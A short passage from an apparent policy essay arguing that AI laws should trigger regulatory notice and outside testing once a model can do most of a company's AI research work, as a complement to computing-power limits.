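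Only a test for the ability to automate AI research would identify model A, and it would do so before model A had trained anything. None of these laws or bills uses such a test to decide who has duties. A legislature could add one without defining AGI, by requiring a company to notify a regulator when an AI can do most of its researchers' work. The law could then require the company to let outsiders test each new model before using it to design the next, even if the company never planned to sell either one. This wouldn't replace limits on computing power, which can apply before a model exists, and someone would still have to decide what "most" means. But researchers' work covers far fewer tasks than everything people can do, and the company's records would show whether people or AI were doing it.
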